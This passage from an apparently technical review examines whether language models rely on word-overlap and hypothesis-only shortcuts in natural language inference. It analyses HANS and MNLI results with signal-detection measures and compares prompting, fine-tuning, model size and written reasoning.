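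| BERT, original run | 98% | 88% | 0.9 | −1.6 |
| Crowd workers | 75% | 23% | 1.4 | 0.0 |

Five of the prompted models have a sensitivity (d′) between 1.9 and 2.4, although their accuracy on non-entailed pairs ranges from 60% to 91%. The oldest prompted model, text-davinci-001, got 82% of those pairs right and BERT, in its original run, got only about 12%, yet their sensitivity is similar, at 1.1 and 0.9. Most of that accuracy gap comes from BERT's stronger tendency to answer "entailment".

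The formulas assume that the evidence follows a bell curve for both kinds of pair, that the two curves are equally wide, and that the model keeps the same threshold throughout. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested the equal-width assumption on three models with seven or eight billion parameters answering factual questions. The assumption failed in all 42 conditions, and one curve was often little more than half as wide as the other.

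A failure of that size would matter on HANS. Suppose one curve is 0.6 times as wide as the other, and d′ is adjusted to use an average of the two widths. If the entailed pairs have the wider curve, GPT-4 leads text-davinci-002 by 2.5 to 1.7. If the non-entailed pairs do, text-davinci-002 leads by 2.1 to 1.8. "Similar sensitivity" is therefore only a rough description. The models' opposite leanings are more certain because they are visible in the raw errors. GPT-4 erred mostly by accepting hypotheses that didn't follow, and text-davinci-002 mostly by rejecting ones that did.

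The criterion c shows which answer a model favors on HANS, but not why. A preference for answering "Yes" would make c negative, but so would treating shared words as evidence of entailment, because all the pairs in HANS share words. To distinguish the two causes, we need to compare results on HANS with results on other data, or at least compare results between parts of HANS.

### When the answer is constant

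ChatGLM3-6B is the clearest case of a preference for one answer. When given three demonstrations, it answered "entailment" to all 9,000 HANS pairs. It scored 35.6% on ordinary MNLI pairs, close to the 33.3% that a constant answer would score. Yuan and colleagues also altered the MNLI pairs by adding irrelevant negations to the hypotheses, padding the text with truisms such as "red is red", or rewriting the premises in biblical English. ChatGLM3-6B scored between 32% and 35% on all three versions.

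A model guessing at random could also have got those MNLI scores, but it would not have given 9,000 identical answers on HANS. The model may have followed word overlap on HANS and guessed on everything else, though a constant or nearly constant answer explains both results more simply.

d′ is undefined here because z(100%) is infinite. A common remedy is the log-linear correction, which adds a half to the number of hits or false alarms and one to the number of pairs. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies it to refusals of unsafe requests. With this correction, ChatGLM3-6B has a d′ of exactly 0. Its criterion, c, is −3.4 with 1,500 pairs per label but would be −2.6 with 100, so the size of c means little when a model always gives the same answer.

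Llama 2 Chat 70B had almost the same HANS scores with demonstrations, between 100/2 and 100/4, but it scored 57.8% on the ordinary MNLI pairs, which it could not have done by always giving the same answer. It varied its answers on ordinary pairs but nearly always answered "entailment" on HANS, as it would if it relied on word overlap. The short, formulaic sentences in HANS might also have contributed.

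Yuan and colleagues counted how often each model chose each label without demonstrations, which helps interpret some of the less extreme scores. GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama 2 Chat 7B both chose "neutral" too often on ordinary MNLI pairs. Yet on the constituent part of HANS, where half the pairs are entailed, they answered "entailment" about 64% and 68% of the time. A general preference for "entailment" can't be the reason, since both models leaned away from that answer on MNLI. Llama 2 Chat 13B favoured "entailment" on MNLI as well, so its 96/1 on constituents probably reflects both the word-overlap heuristic and a preference for that answer.

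GPT-4's results on the separate heuristics also count against a constant preference. In the test by Mueller and colleagues, it scored 94/94 on lexical overlap, which gives a criterion of 0. With the log-linear correction, its criterion was about −1.3 on subsequences and −1.0 on constituents. All three sets used the same question and demonstrations, so a constant preference for "Yes" should have appeared in all three. Something about hypotheses that occur word for word in the premise made GPT-4 more likely to answer "Yes".

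A few scores fit neither a word-overlap heuristic nor a preference for one answer. Without demonstrations, Llama 3 70B labelled 84% of the entailed constituent pairs "entailment" and 89% of the non-entailed ones, so its d′ was slightly below 0. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), which tested models on judging whether a person or an AI wrote a text, explains why a bias towards one answer cannot produce a negative d′. Such a bias moves the threshold equally for every item, but a negative d′ means that the evidence itself ranks the items in the wrong order. Word overlap can't explain the score on HANS either, since the entailed and non-entailed pairs both have full overlap. More likely, the model misread certain constructions.

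### Errors that come from the scoring

HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, but many prompts split non-entailment into neutral and contradiction. McCoy and colleagues considered either converting the highest-scoring label to one of the two HANS labels or adding the scores for neutral and contradiction. The choice made little difference because their fine-tuned models nearly always gave one label more than half of the probability. A prompted model may spread its probability more evenly. If it gives entailment 40%, neutral 35% and contradiction 25%, the highest-scoring label is entailment, but adding the scores gives non-entailment 60%.

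When the model writes its answer as text, the sum isn't available because only the chosen label is visible. Yuan and colleagues do not state how they converted the answers to their three-label prompt. The conversion also affects the model's apparent leaning. A model that picks among three labels at random has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 33%, which gives a criterion of +0.4. It would look as reluctant as text-davinci-002 does in the table above, even though it has no preference among the labels. Criteria from a three-label prompt and a yes-or-no prompt are therefore not directly comparable.

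Replies that fit no label can distort a score more. When Mueller and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-Turbo to write out its reasoning first, it scored 8% on entailed pairs and 9% on the others. If every reply had contained a clear "Yes" or "No", the model would have had to answer "Yes" to 8% of the entailed pairs and 91% of the others, telling them apart very well but almost always giving the wrong answer. It is much more likely that most replies did not end in the expected form, "The answer is Yes" or "The answer is No", and were marked wrong. Mueller and colleagues don't explain the score, but they mention that in another task, without demonstrations, models sometimes produced labels that nobody had asked for.

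The rule for scoring replies that fit no label can create an apparent bias by itself. Suppose a model never gives a usable answer. If the experimenter marks every reply as an error, the model scores 0% on both entailment and non-entailment items. If the experimenter counts everything other than "entailment" as non-entailment, the model scores 0% on entailment items and 100% on non-entailment items, so it appears to have an extreme preference for non-entailment. HANS results from written answers should therefore include the share of replies that fit no label.

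### Sentences that people misread

Some errors on HANS may come from sentences that are hard to read. McCoy and colleagues found that crowd workers scored 76% on HANS, and they cite a separate study in which crowd workers scored 92% on MNLI, so HANS is harder for untrained readers. Linguists scored 97% on HANS, which suggests that its labels are mostly correct.

The crowd workers' d′ of 1.4 is lower than that of GPT-4 or text-davinci-002, but their criterion is almost exactly 0. This comparison slightly favors the crowd workers because it excludes participants who failed the control questions. Those who passed spent about nine seconds on each example, while those who failed spent about four.

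Three of the five non-entailed subsequence templates have openings that mislead the reader, as in "Before the actors presented the professors advised the manager". A model that failed all three and passed the other two would score 40% on the non-entailed subsequence pairs. GPT-4 scored 48% in the test by Mueller and colleagues, so such misreadings could account for many of its errors there. They would not explain its 49% on constituents, where the templates have no such openings. Comparing the accuracy of people and models on each template would show how far they make the same mistakes.

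### Controls that would separate the explanations

The most direct control is a set of non-entailed pairs with low overlap. A model with a constant preference for "entailment" would accept these as readily as the HANS pairs, and a model that relies on overlap would mostly reject them. *Looking at the Overlooked* (2022) made this comparison for fine-tuned encoders by grouping pairs according to the share of overlapping words. These are some of its results for BERT, with d′ and c calculated from them:

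| Word overlap | Accuracy, entailed | Accuracy, non-entailed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 99.7% | 13.3% | 1.6 | −1.9 |
| 80% to under 100% | 92.9% | 83.0% | 2.4 | −0.3 |
| 60% to under 80% | 85.2% | 86.2% | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| 20% to under 40% | 64.5% | 95.1% | 2.0 | +0.6 |

As word overlap fell, BERT's criterion moved steadily from a strong lean towards "entailment" to a lean against it, while its sensitivity changed much less. A constant preference for one answer would have left the criterion roughly unchanged, so this is good evidence that BERT's low HANS score involved word overlap.

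The sudden drop at full overlap probably has another cause. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* reports that a fine-tuned model scored 56.2% on HANS's non-entailed pairs but 93.6% on non-entailed MNLI pairs with more than 80% overlap. HANS uses passives and adverbs such as "probably" in ways that are rare in MNLI, and these unfamiliar constructions may lower the score. A fair control for a prompted model would keep the grammar of each HANS pair and change only the words its two sentences share.

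*Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (2025) treats high and low word overlap as separate biases in large language models, with overlap above 80% favouring entailment and overlap below 20% favouring neutral. This is the right contrast, but it would have to be combined with HANS-like sentences to explain a HANS score.

Rewording the labels or the question would test whether a model favours a particular answer word. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) found such preferences when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged who had won a debate. GPT-4 favoured "B" when the sides were called A and B, and "−1" when they were called 1 and −1, but showed little bias when they were called M and N. On HANS, an experimenter could replace "Is it definitely true that the lawyer danced?" with "Could it be false that the lawyer danced?", which makes "Yes"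 the correct answer for non-entailed pairs. A model that favours "Yes" would then make its mistakes on the entailed pairs, whereas a model that relies on overlap would still fail on the non-entailed ones.

Recording the label scores as well as the written answer removes the problem of unusable replies. It also lets us measure sensitivity with the area under the ROC curve, which, as Cacioli notes, doesn't depend on bell curves. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen entailed pair receives a higher entailment score than a randomly chosen non-entailed one. Adding the same amount to every entailment score leaves the area unchanged, so a constant preference for one answer doesn't affect it.

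Even label scores may understate the information a model represents. Laubrock trained simple classifiers on the internal states of several models and found that the classifiers could distinguish true negated statements from false ones almost perfectly. Several of the base models did not use this information in their answers. A poor HANS score might likewise come from a model failing to use information it represents when it answers, and none of the three controls would reveal this.

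Few tests of prompted models have used these controls on HANS. Neither Mueller and colleagues nor Yuan and colleagues report results for low-overlap pairs built like the HANS sentences, or for HANS with reworded labels. Smith and colleagues came closest. They shifted Megatron-Turing's label scores to offset its overall preference for one answer, and the remaining differences between the heuristics were too large for a constant preference to explain.

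Answer preferences remain a problem in newer models. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) found them in GPT-4o and in open-weight models, most strongly in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and corrected for them using the probabilities of the answer words. It tested the models on MNLI, RTE and ANLI rather than HANS, so its results do not show whether they rely on word overlap once the preference is removed.

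## Do training method, model size or written reasoning change the reliance?

Fine-tuning a small model on a few dozen or a few hundred examples can make it rely on shared words far more than when it is only prompted. Larger models and much longer training weaken this effect. The evidence on instruction tuning, the size of prompted models and written reasoning is mixed. Some reported changes in accuracy on non-entailed pairs are large, but many of these come with an opposite change on entailed pairs. In those cases the model became more or less likely to answer "entailment" without getting much better or worse at distinguishing the two kinds of pair.

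### Fine-tuning on a few examples

In prompt-based fine-tuning, the researcher writes each sentence pair as a text with a gap, then adjusts the model's weights until it fills the gap with the right label word. Ordinary fine-tuning instead adds a new classifier that starts from random weights. Papers often call a model trained with prompt-based fine-tuning a "few-shot prompt-based model", which is confusing because the model's weights have changed.

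Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, tested the larger version of RoBERTa before and after such training. They put the gap between the premise and the hypothesis, as in "The managers near the scientist resigned? ___, the scientist resigned." "Yes" stood for entailment, "Maybe" for neutral and "No" for contradiction. RoBERTa learned to fill in missing words during pretraining, so it could attempt the task without any labelled pairs. The researchers then fine-tuned it on 16 to 512 MNLI examples per label, drawing five random samples at each size. These are the median results:

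| Training | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| None, prompt only | 51.1% | 62.6% |
| Prompt-based, 512 examples per label | 84.3% | 54.8% |
| The same, with a penalty for changing the weights | 82.7% | 60.2% |
| The same, with the first 18 of 24 layers frozen | 76.5% | 61.6% |
| New classifier, 512 examples per label | 81.4% | 52.6% |

Fine-tuning made RoBERTa much better at MNLI but worse at HANS. The decline was greatest on lexical overlap, where accuracy reached 100% on entailed pairs and fell below 10% on non-entailed pairs. Results were almost the same with three other prompt wordings. After an immediate drop, more passes over the same examples made little difference, which suggests that the number of examples matters more than the number of training steps.

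Utama and colleagues attribute the drop to the lack of counterexamples in such small samples. Based on McCoy and colleagues' counts for the whole MNLI training set, a random sample of 1,536 pairs (512 per label) would contain about eight pairs that support the lexical-overlap heuristic and one that contradicts it.

Their remedy treats the problem as forgetting. The model already had some ability to ignore word overlap, and fine-tuning overwrote it. They therefore added a term to the training loss that grows as the weights move away from their pretrained values:

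L = α · L_task + (1 − α) · (λ/2) · Σ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

L_task is the usual error on the labelled examples, θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ* is its value before fine-tuning, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The factor α rises from near 0 to near 1 during training, so the penalty dominates at first and the task error later. This method recovered 5.4 of the 7.8 points lost on HANS and lowered the MNLI score by only 1.6 points. Freezing most of the layers preserved slightly more of the HANS score but lowered the MNLI score by nearly eight points.

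Before fine-tuning, though, the model scored only 62.6%, which is 12.6 points above chance, and the scoring method may have inflated its accuracy on non-entailed pairs. The researchers added the probabilities of "Maybe" and "No", so a model that spread its probability evenly over the three words would have answered "non-entailment" every time. That would have scored 50% overall, so the 62.6% does show some ability to tell the pairs apart.

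Even fewer examples can produce the heuristic. Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022), in *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, fine-tuned the same model with prompts on only 16 MNLI examples per label. It then scored 98.7% on HANS's entailed pairs and 7.4% on the non-entailed pairs, a gap about as large as BERT's after training on all of MNLI. With SNLI examples, the scores were 91.3% and 31.7%, and they varied a lot between runs. The "prompt-based" models in the title are fine-tuned, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model only reads the same 48 examples as demonstrations.

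### Fine-tuning and prompting at equal size

In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) compared prompting and fine-tuning on the same models. They objected that earlier studies had compared prompted GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, with fine-tuned RoBERTa, which has about 350 million, so a better score for GPT-3 could come from its size. They used seven models from Meta's OPT family, with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, and gave each model 16 examples from RTE or MNLI, either as demonstrations in the prompt or as training data for prompt-based fine-tuning. They repeated this with ten different sets of examples and tested the models on the lexical-overlap part of HANS.

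| Parameters | Lead of fine-tuning, RTE examples | Lead of fine-tuning, MNLI examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 3 points | 1 point |
| 6.7 billion | 12 points | 9 points |
| 13 billion | 11 points | 8 points |
| 30 billion | −2 points | 0 points |

Fine-tuning did better than prompting for mid-sized models and about the same for the largest. A prompted 30-billion-parameter model beat a fine-tuned 125-million-parameter one by 11 points with RTE examples and 7 with MNLI examples. Comparing models of such different sizes can make prompting look more robust when the difference is really due to size.

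Fine-tuning's lead on HANS doesn't mean that it protects a model from the heuristic, because most of that lead was over models that could hardly do the task. Most of the prompted models scored close to 50%. With MNLI demonstrations, only the 30-billion-parameter model did well, and only in four of its ten runs. The scores also combine both labels, so they don't show what kind of errors the models made.

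The results seem to contradict those of Utama and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning lowered the HANS score, but the models differ in size. RoBERTa-large has 355 million parameters, about as many as the second-smallest OPT model. When Mosbach and colleagues increased the number of training examples to 128, the smallest OPT models got better at MNLI and RTE, but their HANS scores stayed low. Larger models also improved on HANS. In a poster for the paper, Mosbach and colleagues add that their findings extend to Pythia, another family of open models, and to LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

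Reliance also depends on when training stops. When Mosbach and colleagues kept the version of each model that did best on ordinary RTE or MNLI pairs, only the largest models did well on HANS. When they chose by HANS score, models as small as 2.7 billion parameters often did well. Fifty HANS examples were enough to identify the good versions. Choosing versions this way helps only developers who already know which shortcut to look for.

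### Larger models and longer training

The effect of model size is clearer with full fine-tuning. In *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022) trained two sizes of BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI. They tested each model on the lexical-overlap part of HANS after one and after six passes through the training data, and took the median of six runs.

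| Model | Entailed / non-entailed, one pass | Entailed / non-entailed, six passes |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, base | 97% / 4% | 62% / 44% |
| BERT, large | 91% / 28% | 83% / 68% |
| RoBERTa, base | 99% / 10% | 98% / 77% |
| RoBERTa, large | 100% / 81% | 100% / 92% |

Larger models and longer training both raised accuracy on non-entailed pairs, sometimes by more than 60 points. Ordinary MNLI accuracy barely changed. For the large BERT, it rose by about one point between the first and sixth training passes.

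Bandel and colleagues measure reliance as accuracy on entailed pairs minus accuracy on non-entailed pairs. The base BERT's gap fell from 94 points to 18, while its average accuracy over the two labels rose only from about 50% to 53%. It no longer labeled almost every pair "entailment", but it still did little better than chance. The large BERT and both versions of RoBERTa did learn to distinguish the pairs better.

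Training on a little data and training on a lot had opposite effects on the large RoBERTa. Its accuracy on non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs fell below 10% after prompt-based fine-tuning on 1,536 examples, but was 81% after one pass through all of MNLI and 92% after six. The training methods also differed, so the amount of data may not explain the whole difference. Still, the results fit the explanation based on counterexamples, because a small sample contains almost no counterexamples, while the full set contains a few hundred and repeated passes give the model more chances to learn from them.

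To find out why size helps, Bandel and colleagues compared the pretrained models on 3,000 unseen sentences, sorted from probable to improbable. Larger and smaller models predicted probable sentences about equally well, but on improbable ones the larger models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, was 15% to 33% lower. The researchers infer that larger models learn more from rare cases, which would include MNLI's few counterexamples. They did not test this link directly. Their explanation also has little bearing on prompted models, which are not trained on those counterexamples.

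### Do larger prompted models rely more on shortcuts?

Yuan and colleagues claim nearly the opposite for prompted models, that larger ones are more likely to use shortcuts, with or without demonstrations. They base this mainly on the three sizes of Llama 2 Chat.

Their results without demonstrations don't support the claim. On non-entailed subsequence pairs, the models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters scored 46%, 6% and 54%. On constituents they scored 25%, 1% and 35%, and on lexical overlap all three scored between 40% and 42%. The 13-billion model was by far the worst on subsequence and constituents, and the 70-billion model was the best on both.

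With three demonstrations, accuracy on non-entailed pairs fell steadily as model size increased. On lexical overlap it went from 75% to 49% to 4%, and it also fell with size on the other two heuristics. But the larger models correctly labeled more of the entailed pairs. Averaged over all three heuristics and both labels, the models scored 57%, 58% and 51%, so none was good at the task. The 70-billion-parameter model did worst because it answered "entailment" almost every time.

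The two Llama 3 models give a similar result. Without demonstrations, the 70-billion-parameter model scored 11% on non-entailed constituent examples, against 40% for the 8-billion one, but it did better on lexical overlap. Their overall HANS accuracies were 71.0% and 71.5%. The drop on constituents is real, since the larger model's average over both labels was also lower there, at 48% against 60%. This result covers only one heuristic in one pair of models, so it is weak evidence for a general rule.

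Other comparisons favour larger models. Megatron-Turing did far better than the much smaller GPT-2, though the two differ in training data as well as size. *Lost in Inference* gives better evidence, because it found that larger models did better within the same model family. But those gains are in overall accuracy, so a larger share of a larger model's errors could still be ones that the heuristic would produce.

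Mueller and colleagues found no simple relationship between model size and reliance across model families. They estimate that text-davinci-001, -002 and -003 have about the same number of parameters, yet these models scored 82%, 91% and 70% on non-entailed pairs. The type of training seemed to matter more than size among the models they tested.

### Instruction tuning

The most suggestive evidence on instruction tuning comes from PaLM. In Mueller and colleagues' direct-answer test, PaLM classified 60% of non-entailed pairs correctly, while its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM, classified 39% correctly. Flan-PaLM did worse than PaLM on all three heuristics.

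Flan-PaLM also labelled 299 of the 300 entailed pairs as entailment, compared with PaLM's 293. With the log-linear correction, sensitivity (d′) is about 2.2 for PaLM and 2.3 for Flan-PaLM, while the criterion c moves from −0.9 to −1.4. Instruction tuning seems to have made the model more likely to answer "entailment" on HANS without making it worse at distinguishing entailed from non-entailed pairs. The d′ values are imprecise because, with scores this close to 100%, they depend on a handful of errors.

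OpenAI's models show a drop of the same size, from 91% for text-davinci-002 to 70% for text-davinci-003. But both models were already instruction-tuned. The later one also had reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of output that people prefer. Its accuracy on entailed pairs rose from 72% to 97%, so the model again moved towards "entailment", and its d′ rose from 1.9 to 2.4.

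Code-davinci-002 and its instruction-tuned version, text-davinci-002, are a closer parallel to PaLM and Flan-PaLM. Here instruction tuning had the opposite effect, raising accuracy on non-entailed pairs from 81% to 91% and lowering accuracy on entailed pairs from 92% to 72%. This suggests that instruction tuning doesn't generally strengthen the heuristics.

The difference could arise if only some of the tuning mixtures included SNLI or MNLI, but Mueller and colleagues do not report whether any did. They describe Flan-PaLM's tuning data only as human demonstrations and note that exact information about the training data of the models they tested is not public.

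Even a full list of datasets would not settle the cause, because each pair of models is a single case tested with one prompt format, and the changes to OpenAI's models may have included more than the named training step. Mueller and colleagues call their evidence against reinforcement learning preliminary and ask for controlled tests. To test instruction tuning this way, researchers would tune one copy of a base model on the full mixture and another on the same mixture without its NLI tasks, then run both on HANS and on low-overlap pairs.

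### Written reasoning that made scores worse

The two main studies reach opposite conclusions about whether chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, helps with HANS. It might help because a model that works out who did what to whom should be able to detect when the hypothesis reverses the roles.

Mueller and colleagues found that written reasoning usually lowered accuracy on non-entailed pairs. The table leaves out GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose replies were probably unusable. It gives scores for entailed pairs first, then non-entailed pairs. The values of d′ and c are calculated from these scores, using the log-linear correction where a model made almost no errors.

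| Model | Direct | With reasoning | d′, direct → reasoning | c, direct → reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | 56/82 | 99/2 | 1.1 → 0.3 | +0.4 → −2.2 |
| code-davinci-002 | 92/81 | 97/59 | 2.3 → 2.1 | −0.3 → −0.8 |
| text-davinci-002 | 72/91 | 97/57 | 1.9 → 2.1 | +0.4 → −0.9 |
| text-davinci-003 | 97/70 | 100/48 | 2.4 → 2.5 | −0.7 → −1.3 |
| GPT-4 | 97/64 | 97/58 | 2.2 → 2.1 | −0.8 → −0.8 |
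| PaLM | 98/60 | 99/55 | 2.3 → 2.5 | −0.9 → −1.1 |
| Flan-PaLM | 100/39 | 100/46 | 2.3 → 2.8 | −1.4 → −1.5 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 94/68 | 98/51 | 2.0 → 2.1 | −0.5 → −1.0 |
| CodeLlama (34B) | 89/69 | 68/79 | 1.7 → 1.3 | −0.4 → +0.2 |

Seven of the nine models did worse on non-entailed pairs, but for six of those seven, sensitivity changed by about 0.2 or less. The main change was that several models became much more inclined to answer "entailment". Only text-davinci-001 lost most of its ability to distinguish entailed from non-entailed pairs.

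Mueller and colleagues conclude that written reasoning makes models rely more on the heuristics. They may be right, but they did not run the prompts on low-overlap pairs, so the models could simply have become more likely to answer "Yes" in general. With written reasoning, code-davinci-002's accuracy on non-entailed pairs fell much more on constituents (from 74% to 35%) than on lexical overlap (from 99% to 94%).

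The reasoning that the researchers wrote for their demonstrations may have contributed, because it describes grammar without explaining the label. One demonstration identifies the agent of both sentences, the object and the position of a verb, then answers "Yes" without saying why those facts make the hypothesis true. A model that copies this pattern on HANS will find the same nouns and verbs in both sentences, but the demonstration doesn't show how to answer when their roles differ.

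The published sample output shows how this can fail. The premise is "The lawyer was advised by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The lawyer advised the actor." The output lists the lawyer as the subject of the first sentence but wrongly lists the actor as the subject of the second. It also assigns each verb to the wrong sentence. It then gives the answer "Yes", even though it listed different subjects for the two sentences.

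### Written reasoning that seemed to help

Without demonstrations, Yuan and colleagues told the model to think step by step and decide whether the hypothesis was true, false or impossible to determine. With demonstrations, they added analyses that GPT-4 had written for three MNLI examples. They conclude that written reasoning notably reduces reliance on shortcuts. For example, GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy on non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs rose from 38.7% to 75.3% with demonstrations.

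That gain mostly reverses the drop that the demonstrations had caused. Without demonstrations, the same model scored 83.8% when it answered directly and 77.3% when it reasoned first.

Across the models tested, written reasoning raised accuracy on non-entailed pairs more often with demonstrations than without them. Without demonstrations, reasoning raised accuracy in 11 of the 24 combinations of model and heuristic, lowered it in 12 and left one unchanged. With demonstrations, it raised accuracy in 16 and lowered it in 8. Twelve of those 16 gains came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, the two larger Llama 2 models and ChatGLM3-6B, which had mostly answered "entailment" when given demonstrations without reasoning.

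Averaging over the three heuristics and both labels gives each model's overall HANS accuracy:

| Model | No demonstrations: direct | No demonstrations: reasoning | Three demonstrations: direct | Three demonstrations: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 90% | 91% | 91% | 90% |
| Gemini-Pro | 74% | 70% | 74% | 66% |
| Mistral-7B | 68% | 75% | 70% | 64% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 63% | 65% | 59% | 69% |
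| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 54% | 53% | 57% | 55% |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 57% | 57% | 58% | 53% |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 56% | 59% | 51% | 64% |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 53% | 54% | 50% | 53% |

On this measure, written reasoning did not consistently help on HANS. When the prompt had demonstrations, it helped GPT-3.5-Turbo and the largest Llama 2 model considerably but hurt five of the eight models.

Results on only one half of the test can be misleading. Yuan and colleagues single out a gain of 40.9 points by Llama 2 Chat 13B on non-entailed constituents without demonstrations, but the model's accuracy on entailed constituents fell by 42 points at the same time. It had exchanged one kind of error for the other, so its average stayed at 48%.

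Written reasoning barely changed GPT-4's overall score. Without demonstrations, it raised accuracy on non-entailed constituents from 80% to 94% but lowered it on subsequences from 74% to 61%. It may help with conditions such as "if" or "unless" because the model can name and explain them. It may help less with a sentence like "The senator near the lawyer danced", where the model misreads who danced and then reasons from that misreading.

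Some of the printed explanations fit this account. For the premise "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers" and the hypothesis that the professor recommended them, Gemini-Pro wrote that the hypothesis "simply restates the same idea". In another example, a model misread "The doctors that believed the managers introduced the bankers" as a report of what the doctors believed. In both cases, the answer followed from the misreading in the written analysis.

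Yuan and colleagues also tried to score the quality of the explanations automatically. A separate NLI model compared every pair of steps, including the final answer, and marked an explanation as inconsistent if any pair had more than a one-in-three probability of contradiction. By this test, only 11% of GPT-4's explanations for non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs were consistent, although GPT-4 got all of those pairs right. A correct explanation of why two sentences conflict has to mention both, which probably triggers the test, so the low scores are poor evidence that the reasoning was bad.

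The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Mueller and colleagues' direct-answer scores on non-entailed pairs were mostly between 60% and 91%, which left plenty of room for them to fall. The largest gains that Yuan and colleagues report started from scores near zero. The studies also used different kinds of reasoning and different numbers of answer options, and neither group tested the other's prompts. A direct test would keep the model, demonstrations and labels fixed and change only the reasoning text.

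### Explanations for every label

A more recent method makes the model argue for each possible answer. Honda and Oka (2025), in *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, start from an earlier technique in which each demonstration includes a machine-written explanation of its correct label. They add explanations for the incorrect labels too. Given a new pair x, the model writes a case for entailment, one for neutral and one for contradiction, then chooses the label y with the highest probability given all three:

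p(y | r_entailment, r_neutral, r_contradiction, x)

This could help on HANS in particular, because the model has to describe how the hypothesis might be false or undecided before answering "entailment".

Each model received eight demonstrations, taken from SNLI for the HANS tests and from ANLI's own training data for the ANLI tests. GPT-4o wrote the explanations, and the scores are averages over four random selections of demonstrations and test pairs. On HANS, GPT-4o scored 88.1% when it answered directly, 86.4% with one explanation and 88.9% with an explanation for every label. The direct score varied by about 2.5 points across selections, so these differences are too small to show an effect. The method helped much more on the first round of ANLI, where GPT-4o's score rose from 70.7% to 77.4%.

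Honda and Oka tested five models, including DeepSeek-R1-8B, a small model trained to reason at length before answering. For each model, explaining every label beat both alternatives on at least six of eight difficult test sets, one of which was HANS. Their main results give only overall accuracy, so GPT-4o, which scored 88%, could still tend to accept false hypotheses that repeat part of the premise.

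## Can prompted models find the label without the premise?

Some can, at least on MNLI. In a 2026 test, OLMo 3 32B, an open base model, chose the right label for about 56% of MNLI pairs after researchers deleted the premise. Guessing would give 33%, and a simple classifier trained on MNLI's hypotheses scored 54%. It is much less clear that such a model relies on the hypothesis when it is also given the premise.

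Discussions of hypothesis-only cues often conflate three questions: whether a dataset's hypotheses give away the label, whether a prompted model can exploit them when the premise is missing, and whether it does so when the premise is present. Training a classifier on hypotheses alone, as Poliak and colleagues did, tests only the first. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), which tests models that judge where other AI systems went wrong, makes the same distinction.

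Researchers test what a prompted model can do with part of the input by leaving the rest out of the prompt. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) gave models the answer options to multiple-choice questions without the questions. The NLI equivalent is to leave the premise blank. Success is harder to interpret here than with a trained classifier, because a language model can use more than word counts. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) examined the written reasoning of 12 models that saw only the options, and found strategies that went beyond shallow cues. In NLI, a model might also label a hypothesis from world knowledge.

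### Measuring what survives when words are missing

The most thorough test of prompted models is *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, by Aarne Talman and Stergios Chatzikyriakidis. They tested eight large language models. Four had open weights: Qwen3.8-27B, Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B, and the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 3, whose training data are public. They ran the other four, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7, through a cloud service. They gave each model a premise and a hypothesis and asked it to answer "entailment", "neutral" or "contradiction", in most runs without demonstrations.

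They then deleted every noun from both sentences in one condition, kept only the nouns and verbs in another, and deleted the whole premise in a third. Without nouns, "Two dogs are running through a field" becomes "Two are running through a".

Damaged input pushes many models towards a single answer, which complicates scoring. Muse Glimmer gave the same label to 96% of MNLI pairs when their nouns were removed. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore used centred accuracy wherever they had the models' scores for each answer word. For each kind of damage, they averaged each answer's score over all the test pairs, subtracted that average from the answer's score on every pair, and then picked the answer with the highest adjusted score.

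Suppose "neutral" has an average score of −0.5 and "entailment" an average of −1.5, and on one particular pair they score −0.6 and −1.0. The raw scores favour "neutral". Subtracting the averages gives −0.1 and +0.5, so the answer becomes "entailment", whose score on this pair is well above its average. The method works without access to the correct labels. It works best when the labels are about equally common, as in MNLI, because otherwise it also removes a justified preference for the more common labels.

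Models also differ in how well they do on intact pairs, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis report the share of above-chance performance that a model retains:

R = 100 · (s_pert − c) / (s_clean − c)

Here s_pert is the score on damaged input, s_clean is the score on intact input, and c is the chance level, which is 33.3% with three labels. R is 100% if the damage causes no loss and 0% if the score falls to chance. Removing nouns from MNLI pairs lowered OLMo 3 32B's centred accuracy by 17.5 points, from 90.8% to 73.3%, so its R is 100 · (73.3 − 33.3) / (90.8 − 33.3), or 70%.

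Centring can change the result a great deal. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave one label to 87% of MNLI pairs without nouns. It kept 22% of its above-chance performance by raw accuracy, but 49% by centred accuracy.

The table gives R for the six models with answer scores. The ANLI figures are averages over its three rounds.

| Model | No nouns: MNLI | No nouns: ANLI | No premise: MNLI | No premise: ANLI | Only nouns and verbs: MNLI |
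|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 32B | 70% | 19% | 39% | 30% | 38% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68% | 14% | 32% | 24% | 33% |
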